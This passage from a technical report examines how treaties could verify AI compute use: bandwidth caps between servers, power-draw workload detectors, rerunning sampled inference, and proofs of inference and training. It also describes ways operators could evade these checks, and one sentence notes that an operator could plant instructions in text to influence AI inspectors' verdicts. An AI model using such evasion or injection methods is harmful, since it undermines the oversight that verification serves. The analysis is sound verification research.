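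If training methods never changed, almost any limit between those figures would work. To allow for better methods, the example assumes that developers can synchronize the copies 100 times less often and compress each exchange a hundredfold, which cuts the bandwidth needed to 13.1 MB per second. The suggested limit is about 100 times lower, at 125 KB (1 megabit) per second, so that even a run using both methods would take about 100 times as long. The two assumed savings come from separate experiments, one on small models and one on fine-tuning, so the combined 10,000-fold saving is a rough guess.

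The limit also has to slow training that splits the layers of one model across groups. Each group then passes on thousands of intermediate numbers for every token. With 5,000 two-byte numbers per token, the link would carry

$$\frac{125{,}000 \text{ bytes per second}}{5{,}000 \times 2 \text{ bytes per token}} = 12.5 \text{ tokens per second}$$

Meta's run processed about 2.6 million.

To enforce the limit, the operator would install network equipment with a physical switch between a slow and a fast setting. Inspectors and cameras could check the switch, and a metal enclosure around each group could block hidden radio links. The biggest inconvenience is that loading Llama 3.1 405B at 125 KB per second would take about 75 days, so the example lets the operator use the fast setting perhaps once every 48 hours.

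### The test on two servers

Sarbakysh and Moskvin rented two servers from Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, connected by one 100-gigabit Ethernet link. Software on each server reported the traffic every 15 seconds. They settled on a limit of 1 MB per second, eight times the limit in the 2024 example, and added a second alarm for more than 2 GB in an hour. For steady traffic the second alarm is stricter, since 2 GB an hour is about 0.56 MB per second.

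| Workload | Model | Traffic between the servers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights; a small mixture-of-experts model | 2–3 GB/s |
| Text inference | Llama 2 with 70 billion weights | About 10 kB/s |
| Image generation | Stable Diffusion XL | Bursts of about 700 kB/s |
| Video generation | Wan 2.2 | Less than images, with long gaps between bursts |
| Loading a model before inference | – | Above 1 MB/s |

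Training traffic was therefore 2,000 to 3,000 times the limit. Some of it was sent because the training software stored only a share of the weights on each chip, so the chips had to fetch the rest from one another at every step, in addition to exchanging gradients. A leaner setup would have sent less data, but still far more than the limit.

The text inference figure is close to a best case, because Llama 2 fit on a single server and only prompts and replies had to cross the link. Frontier models span many servers, and the test was too small to show how well a boundary around all of them would work.

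Image generation came closest to the bandwidth limit. The servers received one image request every two seconds and sent data in bursts of 700 kB per second, which suggests about 1.4 MB per image. A service that generated images 50% faster would have exceeded the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend tailoring the limit to each cluster's work and letting operators negotiate a higher one if they show that their inference needs it. That is reasonable, but each exception makes the limit a weaker barrier to training.

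Loading the model exceeded the limit. At two bytes per weight, Llama 2 takes up 140 GB, which would take 39 hours to load at 1 MB per second. One remedy is to tolerate rare bursts. Another is to load the weights through a server that the verifier trusts, which checks them before passing them on. The second remedy costs more, but it would also expose the weight refreshes of reinforcement learning, since each refresh would load new weights.

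The setup ran as ordinary software on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it trivially easy to spoof. They see it as a way for companies within one country to build confidence, not yet as a tool for checking a hostile government. Amodo, the hardware firm with a pilot on Nvidia racks, built a limiter on separate network processors at about the same time. A hard cap in such equipment would also fix a weakness of the 15-second samples, which can miss short bursts.

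### Synchronizing every 500 steps

The test included one attempt to train with much less traffic, using a method called DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication). Google DeepMind researchers introduced it in 2023 for training one model on several clusters with poor connections between them. Each copy of the model starts from the same weights $w$ and makes $H$ updates on its own text without contacting the others, ending at weights $w_i$. The copies then pool the changes:

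$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w - w_i), \qquad w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha\,\Delta$$

Here $N$ is the number of copies and $\alpha$ sets how far the shared weights move. If $\alpha$ is 1, the new weights are the average of the copies' weights. DiLoCo also carries over part of the previous change, a technique called momentum. The pooled change $\Delta$ has one number per weight, so each exchange is as large as an ordinary gradient exchange, but the exchanges happen $H$ times less often.

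Going so long between exchanges does some harm to the model. In *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025), a language model trained on two machines had a perplexity (lower is better) of 34.1 with an exchange at every step, 35.4 with one every 128 steps and 36.4 with one every 512. With four machines, exchanging every 128 steps gave a slightly better result than exchanging at every step. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, earlier experiments found that exchanging every 500 steps did little harm to a model with 150 million weights, but did clearer harm than exchanging every 125 steps to one with 1.1 billion.

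Researchers are still improving the method. The 2025 experiments also included a modified version that exchanged data every 128 steps but sent 6.7 GB in total instead of 94 GB, with almost the same perplexity. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) looks for better ways to combine the copies. Google is also still working on DiLoCo for pretraining (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, 2026).

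Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained the 8-billion-weight Llama model with one exchange between servers every 500 steps. This cut total traffic between the servers from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. Instead of a steady 2 GB per second, there was no traffic except for occasional bursts of 150 to 200 MB per second. The bursts easily set off the alarm because they were at least 150 times the limit and about 15,000 times the traffic level of text inference.

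The run was short, however. If the graph shows five-minute averages, as most of the monitoring did, each burst carried 45 to 60 GB, so the 100 GB total allows for only about two bursts. That is enough to show that a single exchange stands out, but it is weak evidence of how a long run would look.

A hard cap would slow training as well as raise an alarm. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, one exchange is 1.34 TB and would take more than 15 days at 1 MB per second. The 500 steps before it would take about 83 minutes at ten seconds each, so the cap would slow the run more than 250-fold. But the 2024 example assumed training that communicates far less, at 13.1 MB per second, and a cap of 1 MB per second would slow that only 13-fold. The right limit therefore depends on the best low-communication method an operator might have, which a verifier may not know.

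### Reinforcement learning and adapters

Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning or adapter training, the two cases where they say the limit may not be effective. Their measurements still help, because each step of a reinforcement learning round resembles something they did test.

| Step of a round | What crosses between groups | Closest workload in the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
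| Rollouts | Prompts and text | Text inference, far below the limit |
| Reward scoring | Text and scores | Text inference, far below the limit |
| Weight updates | Gradients, if the trainer spans several groups | Training, far above the limit |
| Weight refresh | New weights, in one direction | Model loading, above the limit |

In pretraining, every chip takes part in the gradient exchange, so a bandwidth limit slows all of the computing. In reinforcement learning, it slows only the updates and the refresh, since rollouts send only text between groups and can run within the limit.

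The limit would still be a serious obstacle for a run like R1-Zero's if the trainer spanned several groups. Exchanging gradients for one round would take about eight months at 1 MB per second, while a whole round would take 18 minutes without a limit. But a single group large enough to serve a frontier model efficiently is also large enough to train a smaller model. The limit also affects less of the computing in runs with a larger share of inference, such as INTELLECT-2.

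Training adapters is another way to reduce traffic between servers. An ordinary exchange for the 8-billion-weight Llama model is 16 GB at two bytes per weight. A rank-16 adapter is roughly 128 times smaller, so its exchange is about 125 MB. At ten seconds per step, traffic would fall from 1.6 GB per second to 12.5 MB per second. Ordinary adapter training would probably still set off the alarm, but its traffic would be about 12 times the limit instead of 1,600 times. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest studying whether adapters could support pretraining as well as later fine-tuning.

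A bandwidth limit between servers restricts training on synthetic data but not generating it. In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warned that the inference used to create training data might one day account for most of the compute used in training, and that interconnect limits would not prevent that inference.

### What detectors of chip activity have covered

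A verifier could also watch the chips instead of the links between them. Several research teams have built detectors that guess what a chip is doing from its power draw or built-in sensors, without seeing any data or relying on traffic between groups. Three recent studies report high accuracy, but none tested rollouts or data generation as a category of work.

| Detector | Signal | Training in the test set | Inference in the test set |
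| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings, once a second | Full training, adapters, 20 families of disguised training | Language models, image classification, speech, image generation |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip | Full fine-tuning, adapters, four kinds of disguised training | Reading prompts only |
| Kimpson | Current to one chip | Full fine-tuning, adapters, five kinds of disguised training | Reading prompts and generating text |

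*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models and classified them as training or not with 98.2% accuracy. Their method relies partly on the extra energy that learning uses, and this signal is absent from rollouts, which involve no learning.

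In Rahman and Tajdari's test set, the workloads closest to reinforcement learning are a family they call online learning, in which a model trains while it appears to be doing inference. The classifier recognized 57% of these workloads at first, and all of them after learning from other kinds of disguised training. But online learning updates weights on the chip that the detector monitors. Cursor's serving machines, for example, don't update weights, because the training happens elsewhere. Rahman and Tajdari tested only single servers with at most eight chips, and they list serving many users at once as one of the gaps in their data.

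In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a test set that is less like rollouts. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their detector separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, but its inference examples only read a batch of prompts and generated no text. Rollouts consist mostly of generation, which draws power differently because the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory.

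These detectors cover adapters, which the bandwidth test did not. The hardest case in both studies was adapter training that the operator disguised as inference. Rahman and Tajdari caught 43% of it when they had not trained their classifier on that disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp caught between 48% and 88%, and at least 98% after adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power during a weight update. So a power probe could complement an interconnect limit where small weight updates are the concern.

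*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) took the opposite approach. Its detector learns only from recordings of permitted work and flags anything that doesn't resemble them. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, and only 0.6% of those in which the chip was generating text as declared. The experiment used one chip and one tiny model, with 168 million weights.

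Text generation is on the permitted list, which makes it hard for this detector to catch reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation. A rollout is text generation, so it would match the recording. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Extending the detector to rollouts would therefore require the operator to declare them as a separate kind of work, and the current would have to look different when the text was for training.

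Detectors can also be unpredictable on work that was not in their training data. Kimpson rebuilt two detectors using Gargiulo and Kulp's recipe and tested them on the new recordings. The one that had learned from disguised training labeled every window of ordinary prompt reading as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time, but missed one of three runs that mixed training with inference. Either detector may therefore be unreliable on rollouts.

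Power draw may help distinguish data generation from serving. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates the power of a serving cluster as a steady load with slow random drift, because requests join and leave the batch all the time. Data generation has a steadier load and might drift less, but so might a batch service, and none of the three test sets contains recordings of either.

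## Rerunning tapped traffic on a declared model

Bandwidth limits and power readings can indicate what kind of work a chip is doing, but not which model it is running. Recomputation can check the model by rerunning a sample of the tapped traffic on the declared one. This can detect reinforcement learning rollouts, because their weights keep changing and stop matching the declared model. It does not detect synthetic data generation, because an approved model can produce the data without breaking any rule about models.

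### From the tap to a verdict

In Cankaya's system overview, the tap sits where a group of AI servers, perhaps a few hundred chips, connects to the rest of the data center. Guards, sensors and enclosures make sure the group has no other connection.

1. The prompt enters the group and the reply leaves it, mixed with everything else on the cable, such as file loads and administrators' commands.
2. The tap computes a hash for each bundle of packets without interpreting the contents, and sends the verifier only the hashes.
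3. The operator keeps the data and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes cover which prompt, reply or file.
4. At any later time, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator must then supply the matching data, and the details needed to repeat the computation, to an isolated set of computers inside the data center.
5. Those computers check the data against the hashes, run the declared model and compare the result with the recorded reply. They also check whether the model is on an approved list.
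6. If everything matches, the verifier learns only that the sampled hashes passed.

The operator, the verifier and a third party each supply at least one set of computers for the isolated facility, and no result leaves until all the sets agree. Neither government has to trust a fast AI chip, because a small, simple computer gives the chip the inputs but withholds the recorded reply. Without that reply, a tampered chip can't fake a match.

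An operator that can't produce the data behind a hash has failed the check. A rerun that gives a different reply is harder to interpret, because the operator may have lied about the model, recorded a detail wrongly or had a hardware fault. Cankaya warns that a treaty would collapse if the verifier treated every technical error as cheating, and that cheating would be easy if every mismatch could pass as an error. The procedure therefore depends on how closely an honest rerun matches the original.

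### How many requests to rerun

The sample can be small because an operator that wants to cheat in secret can't afford to be caught even once. If a share $p$ of the records is false and the verifier reruns $n$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With 3,000 reruns, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching an operator that falsifies 0.1% of its records, however many records there are. The reruns take little compute. In an appendix, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that rerunning 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each would take about 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. One H100 could do that in about an hour at full speed.

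The number of tokens an operator can hide grows with the size of the service, though the percentage doesn't. OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many models, handled about 2 trillion tokens a day in late 2025. At that volume, with 3,000 reruns a day, an operator could falsify about 2 billion tokens, whether in one day or over several months, before the chance of detection reached 95%. That would cover about 30 of the 650 rounds in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, or less than half a percent of Hugging Face's FinePhrase dataset.

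Sampling covers only traffic that crossed the tap. If a hidden job shares the servers with customers' requests and never sends its results out, it leaves no record to rerun. The system overview therefore adds resource accounting, which compares the work accounted for in the records with the work the hardware could have done in the same time. A large gap would be a reason to investigate.

### Why an honest rerun can differ

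AI chips store numbers with limited precision and round after every addition, so the order in which they add can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4. Adding the two 4s first and then adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order depends on the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the server processes together.

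The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then diverges. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through a model with 235 billion weights. The runs produced 80 different replies, even though the software always chose the most likely token.

Their own method tolerates this noise. Like INTELLECT-2's validators, the verifier feeds the whole recorded text through the model in one pass, so a difference at one token doesn't affect the check of the next. Inference software usually picks a token by adding random numbers to the model's scores and taking the highest total:

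$$t = \arg\max_i \left(\ell_i + T g_i\right)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, $g_i$ is the random number and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the replies are. If the operator reveals the seed that generated the random numbers, the verifier can reproduce them and work out which token $\hat t$ the model should have picked. The gap between that token and the recorded one, $t^*$, is

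$$\delta = \left(\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}\right) - \left(\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}\right)$$

The gap is zero when the tokens agree, which happened for over 98% of tokens. The verifier averages the gap over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest machines.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. Within 300 tokens, it reliably detected when an operator had compressed the model's weights to four bits. Smaller deviations were harder to detect. When the correctly configured machines included two types of chip, the method could not reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on the largest model. Even a wrongly configured model often produced more than 95% of the same tokens, so the verifier has to rely on averages over many tokens.

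They also tested fingerprints of the model's internal state, the kind of check INTELLECT-2's validators used. These can detect four-bit compression from just a couple of tokens, but they show only that the text passed through the model, not that the model wrote it.

The exact reruns in Cankaya's paper need no tolerance at all. On Nvidia chips with unmodified inference software, repeated runs were identical to the last bit if five things stayed the same:

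- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the format the operator serves
- the way the operator divides the model among chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests the chip processes together at each step

Only the last of these changes while the service runs, and recording it takes one number per step. The exception was software that adds numbers in whatever order their calculations finish. Among the models tested, this affected Kimi K2 Thinking and some versions of a smaller model, because of the routines that unpacked their compressed weights. Kimi K3's rollout copies also stored most of their weights in half a byte each, so they might have the same problem.

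The verifier doesn't need the same chips either. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips. In a test on part of a model with 4 billion weights, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched the chip's. The program doesn't cover training. It also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, though Cankaya expects no new difficulty there.

An exact rerun can also reveal work that the operator left out of the records. If a server processed eight requests together and the operator recorded seven, the rounding in the rerun would usually differ from the original. But this difference disappears when the server reads prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, or when its software gives the same result however many requests it processes together. DeepSeek developed such software for its V4 models. Treaty negotiators might have to ban software of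 this kind, even though it makes ordinary reruns easier.

### Proofs instead of reruns

A cryptographic proof would make the isolated facility unnecessary, because the verifier could check a reply without any of its equipment handling the operator's data. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) describes a prototype called FlashProve. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It can then prove that a given reply came from that model. Anthropic mentions checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development as one possible use.

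*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the costs for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion of them per token.

| Step | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once per model |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 |
| Checking the proof of a 1,024-token request | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |
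| Overhead compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times per chip, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

Proving every reply would therefore take dozens of times as many chips as the service itself, but the verifier needs only a sample. If FlashProve's speed holds for 6,000-token requests, two H100s could prove about 3,000 requests a day. Cankaya's overview based its estimates on an older system, zkLLM, which needed 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens on an older chip. FlashProve is more than 40 times as fast per token.

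Whether the software is correct may matter more than the headline figure. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the protocol accepts only true statements. But the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe the same protocol, so someone still has to compare them by hand. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, quotes a description of the work as "intermediate progress."

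The workshop report *AViD Workshop 2026* says that proving which version of a model is running is feasible with current methods and useful to companies, for instance to show that customers are using the same model that outsiders tested. However, Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling inference and found none adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself, although commercial technology already existed for 15 of them. Ansari made these ratings two months before FlashProve appeared.

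### Rollouts from changing weights

If the operator declares one fixed model, rollouts will stop matching it after the first weight refresh. How soon a verifier notices depends on the check.

| Workload | Rerun that tolerates noise | Exact rerun | Proof of inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollouts from undeclared weights | Mismatch once the weights have changed enough | Mismatch almost at once | Operator can't produce a valid proof |
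| Rollouts, every version declared | Match | Match | Valid, after a new commitment for each version |
| Synthetic data from an approved model | Match | Match | Valid |

A rerun that allows for differences between chips might accept rollouts from weights a few updates newer than the declared ones. At R1-Zero's learning rate, a single update leaves most of the rounded weights unchanged, whereas four-bit compression alters nearly all of them. Karvonen and colleagues did not test rollouts from slightly newer weights. The changes add up over a long run, so an operator probably could not hide hundreds of updates this way. An exact rerun avoids this problem because it allows no differences.

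An operator can pass every check by declaring each version. A sample rule in Cankaya's overview would require developers to commit every saved version of a model, and its training data, to an independent body. The hash of a version takes up almost no space, but a rerun needs the weights themselves. Keeping all 650 versions that generated R1-Zero's rollouts would take about 870 TB at two bytes per weight, though storing only the changes would take much less. INTELLECT-2's validators already checked rollouts against new weights at every step, so changing weights are not a technical obstacle.

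The pace of model updates would be a bigger problem for FlashProve. R1-Zero's rounds lasted about 18 minutes, less than half the time FlashProve needed to commit to a smaller model on one H100. Cursor's five-hour cycle leaves plenty of time. For shorter rounds, an operator could use more chips, or the verifier could request proofs for only a few randomly chosen versions.

Declaring the versions also reveals the training. A service that registers 650 sets of weights in eight days is doing reinforcement learning, whatever its traffic looks like. If the treaty permits some reinforcement learning, the verifier can use the same records to estimate the FLOP used for rollouts from the size of the model and the number of tokens each version generated. That would help with the draft treaty's uncertainty about whether rollouts count, though the two governments would still have to agree on the rule.

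An operator could instead leave the approved model unchanged, generate a large set of attempts with it, and train a new model on them at a hidden site. Every rerun would match the tapped traffic. But the next round needs attempts from the new model, and these would fail the check unless the operator declared that model, so an operator gets at most one round per declared version at monitored sites. A treaty could limit how often operators may declare new versions. At Cursor's rate of five versions a day, a run with as many rounds as R1-Zero's would take 130 days, and at one version a month it would take 54 years. Developers can adapt by learning more from each round, and it is unclear how much a single very large round could achieve.

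### Synthetic data from an approved model

Generating synthetic data passes every check because it is ordinary inference. Reruns or cryptographic proofs could have shown that SmolLM2 wrote the FinePhrase dataset, but not whether anyone later trained on it, so only a rule about how outputs are used could cover synthetic data.

Cankaya's design allows for such a rule, because the isolated computers can also scan the content for prohibited uses. AI inspectors could read the sampled prompts and return a one-word verdict, which would keep customers' text confidential. Cankaya calls the check against an approved list clear-cut, but says identifying prohibited uses takes judgment. For example, a prompt that asks for a web page to be rewritten as a table could come from a customer or a data generation job. The operator also writes much of the text the inspector reads and could plant instructions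 in it to influence the verdict.

Under Dean and Larsen's purpose limit, a rerun could confirm the model and token count in a company's log entry, but not whether the output fed into training.

Tap records could also help inspectors check synthetic data at the training run that uses it. If developers had to commit the data behind every version of a model, inspectors could pick documents from it at random and ask for the records of the inference that produced them. A dishonest operator could still claim that a person wrote the text.

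### Verifying inference only, or permitted training too

*AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, has the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, the scenario's verification plan starts with inference only and adds verified training later. Inference-only verification establishes that monitored chips run only permitted models, which could support a global pause on training. Training verification checks that training stays within agreed limits, such as limits on FLOP. Lui considers training verification harder but points out that it would let some training continue. Lui objects to putting most of the technical and political effort into inference-only checks, but not to working on them.

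Starting with inference has practical advantages. Cankaya notes that the monitored group can be small for inference, because only text has to cross its boundary. For training, either the boundary has to enclose as many chips as the run uses, or the taps have to handle gradient traffic. The rule for inference is also simpler, since any undeclared weights are a violation. It would stop the reinforcement learning loop at monitored sites.

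Synthetic data is a weakness of this plan. During a pause, every state could use its approved models to build up trillions of tokens of worked solutions and rewritten text. The data is useless until someone trains on it, but a hidden site could do that during the pause, and everyone could do it once the pause ended.

Without these tools, the chips might have to be switched off. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would allow the data centers to reopen. This is a reason to favor the check that will be ready soonest, which is almost certainly the one for inference.

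Checks on training are further off. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes how they could work. The developer commits to the training data, the initial weights and the training procedure before the run. During the run, taps hash the traffic between servers, and the chips hash some of their intermediate results. The auditor then picks steps at random. The developer repeats each one from saved weights and proves that the committed data and procedure lead to the recorded hashes. Unlike earlier cryptographic systems, which prove an approximation of the model, this one would prove the chip's actual arithmetic.

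They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, excluding the cost of producing the proofs. Most of that comes from making the chips' arithmetic repeatable, which is harder in training than in inference. Baker and colleagues had cited an overhead of about 500,000 times for proving training with existing methods. The new figure is far lower partly because the system proves only a sample of the work. Nobody has built the system yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and expect a working demonstration to take about three years. If that timetable is roughly right, waiting to start this work until inference checks are running would leave a long period in which a treaty could permit training only on trust, which supports Lui's caution.

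The proposal also covers only pretraining of models that use all their weights for every token. It excludes mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, as well as reinforcement learning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that covering these would require additions to the proposal rather than a redesign. In reinforcement learning, though, a developer can't commit to the training data in advance, because the model generates it during the run. The developer would have to commit to each batch of rollouts as the model generated it. Reruns could then show that the declared weights produced the batch, and a proof of training could show that the next version came from those weights and that batch. A verifier with both could follow the whole loop and count its FLOP. For synthetic data, the proof of training would show which text the developer trained on and how much computing the training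 took. The total would still omit the computing used to generate the text, unless the developer also had to show where the text came from.

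## Traffic features compared across the workloads

Reruns and proofs need isolated computers and software that no government has yet agreed to use. Until they are in place, a verifier has to rely on a simple tap, which records how much data moves, when, in which direction and between which machines. The table compares five kinds of work on six features, assuming that the operator is not trying to disguise anything. The entries for reinforcement learning cover the whole job, including the trainer.

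| Feature | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Training on live traffic | Synthetic data generation | Ordinary serving | How a verifier could observe it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient synchronization | Every step | Among trainer groups, if there are several | Among trainer groups, if there are several | None | None | Volume and timing |
| Repeated weight refreshes | None | Every few minutes | Every few hours | None | Only when a copy starts or a new model comes out | Volume and timing if full-sized, otherwise content |
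| Movement of outputs to a trainer | None | Soon after generation | Hours or weeks later | Up to months later | None | Not visible, unless the verifier has found the trainer |
| Source of prompts | Stored text | Stored problems, each repeated many times | Customers | Stored text with a few instructions | Customers | Content |
| Load shape | Steady, in lockstep | Bursts, or steady if asynchronous | Daily rise and fall | Steady | Daily rise and fall, but steady for batch orders | Volume and timing |
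| Change of model version | Every step | Every round | Every few hours | None | Every few months | Content (hashes of the weights) |

Gradient synchronization is the only feature that is both clearly visible in traffic volume and timing and absent from ordinary serving. Load shape is just as easy to record, but it doesn't distinguish data generation from a batch service. The movement of outputs to a trainer would show most directly whether inference is feeding training, but it is the hardest feature to observe, because text can sit in storage for months or leave through the same channel as replies to customers.

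Baker and colleagues warn that a verifier can't assume a cluster's apparent inputs and outputs are the real ones. An operator could encode weights or training data in harmless-looking traffic, or generate the training data inside the cluster so that it never crosses a network tap.

### One hour on a 72-chip node

The size of these differences depends on a few numbers, so it helps to work through one case. Take a node of 72 chips and a model with 671 billion weights, the size of DeepSeek-R1. Suppose that pretraining takes ten seconds per step, that weights and gradients take two bytes each, and that a chip generates 10,000 tokens per second at two bytes per token. In one hour:

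- Pretraining exchanges gradients 360 times, and 360 × 1.342 TB ≈ 480 TB in each direction.
- Rollouts with a full refresh every ten minutes need six sets of weights, and 6 × 1.342 TB ≈ 8 TB.
- Any work that generates text emits 72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes × 3,600 ≈ 5 GB.

The table adds some variations. It leaves out prompts, which every node that generates text also has to receive.

| Work on the node | Sends in an hour | Receives in an hour |
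| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining, exchange at every step | 480 TB | 480 TB |
| Pretraining, exchange every 500 steps | 1 TB | 1 TB |
| Rollouts, full refresh every ten minutes | 5 GB | 8 TB |
| Rollouts, full refresh every hour | 5 GB | 1.3 TB |
| Rollouts, refresh 100 times smaller, every ten minutes | 5 GB | 80 GB |
| Rollouts, refresh 100 times smaller, every hour | 5 GB | 13 GB |
| Synthetic data generation | 5 GB | No new weights |
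| Ordinary serving | 5 GB | No new weights |

With full refreshes every ten minutes, a rollout node receives about 1,550 times as much data as it emits, which a verifier would easily notice. With small hourly refreshes, the ratio falls to 2.6. Both ratios depend on assumed settings that the operator controls. R1-Zero refreshed its weights about every 18 minutes (see "A reinforcement learning run inside one data center: DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2"), which would come to 4.5 TB an hour. A hundredfold reduction in refresh size is optimistic for hourly refreshes, since more of the rounded weights change in an hour than in a single update. Cursor's refreshes averaged about 2% of the full model, and at that percentage an hourly refresh would be 27 GB.

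The token figure is also uncertain, and probably too high. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, the startup Lucid Computing's design for limiting traffic, estimates that a 72-chip rack serving a model with 6 trillion weights would generate about 100,000 tokens per second. That is a seventh of the speed assumed here, or 0.7 GB an hour at two bytes per token. But if the node adds 250 bytes of labels to each token, as some commercial services do, the 5 GB estimate rises to about 650 GB.

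A fixed alarm threshold has to suit the size of the node. Sarbakysh and Moskvin set theirs at 2 GB an hour for a four-chip test (see "An experiment with bandwidth limits between servers"), and a compliant 72-chip node sending out 5 GB an hour would trigger the alarm every hour.

Pretraining traffic can also fall to about the level of rollout traffic. If copies of the model exchange weight changes only every 500 steps, a pretraining node sends about 1 TB an hour, slightly less than a rollout node receives with full hourly refreshes. The direction of traffic is then more informative than its volume, because the pretraining node sends as much as it receives, while the rollout node mostly receives.

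For a model of this size, gradients might not cross the boundary at all. Lucid Computing estimates that ordinary training needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 10.7 TB for 671 billion weights. A rack of 72 current Nvidia chips has 13.5 TB of fast memory, so the trainer could plausibly fit in a single rack. By the same estimates, such a rack could do all of R1-Zero's weight updates in about nine hours of computing if the attempts averaged 8,000 tokens, though a real run would take longer. If the trainer did fit in one rack, the only heavy traffic visible from outside would be the weight refreshes.

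### Cached prompts on the move

Some ordinary services move far more data between server groups than those 5 GB of tokens. Many operators now process prompts on one set of chips and generate replies on another, so each request's KV cache (the stored intermediate results of its prompt) must cross the network. *ARK* (2026), a paper on routing these transfers, lists Moonshot's Kimi chatbot and a public deployment of DeepSeek-V3 on 96 chips among the systems built this way.

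Researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University measured how fast chips produce this data in *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026). They define the rate as

$$\Phi(l) = \frac{S(l)}{T(l)}$$

where $S(l)$ is the size of the KV cache for a prompt of $l$ tokens and $T(l)$ is the time the chips take to read that prompt. If the network carries data more slowly than this, the chips end up waiting. The measurements used one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips and prompts of about 32,000 tokens. The last column scales them up to a node of 72 chips that does nothing but read new prompts for an hour.

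| Model | Type | Measured rate, 8 chips | Scaled to 72 chips for one hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Dense | 59.9 Gb/s | 243 TB |
| Qwen3-235B | Dense | 33.4 Gb/s | 135 TB |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Hybrid | 8.3 Gb/s | 33 TB |
| Ring-2.5-1T | Hybrid | 2.6 Gb/s | 10 TB |

A dense model stores results for every token at every layer. In a hybrid model, most layers keep a fixed-size summary instead, so the KV cache grows much more slowly with prompt length.

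The node reading prompts for MiniMax-M2.5 would send half as much data as a pretraining node, without doing any training. Even the model in the table with the least traffic would send more than a rollout node receives with full refreshes every ten minutes. These are upper estimates for real services, where prompts vary in length and chips are sometimes idle. DeepSeek's models also compress the KV cache, a step that reduced the cache's size about 4.5-fold in a different model, Ring-2.5-1T. A node running R1 would therefore probably send less than one running MiniMax-M2.5.

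Agents can increase the traffic further. After an agent runs a command, it adds a short result to a long conversation, and the chips only need to process the new tokens. But operators often choose which chips will write the reply based on how busy those chips are, so the KV cache for the whole conversation may have to move. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) analyzes a week of production records from one application at Alibaba. In the median hour, the average transfer took 1.10 times as long as reading the prompt. This ratio compares times, not bytes, but it suggests that the transfers are a substantial part of the work.

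Operators have little commercial reason to reduce this traffic to help a verifier. *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) calculated the bandwidth the transfers need and concluded that data centers already have enough.

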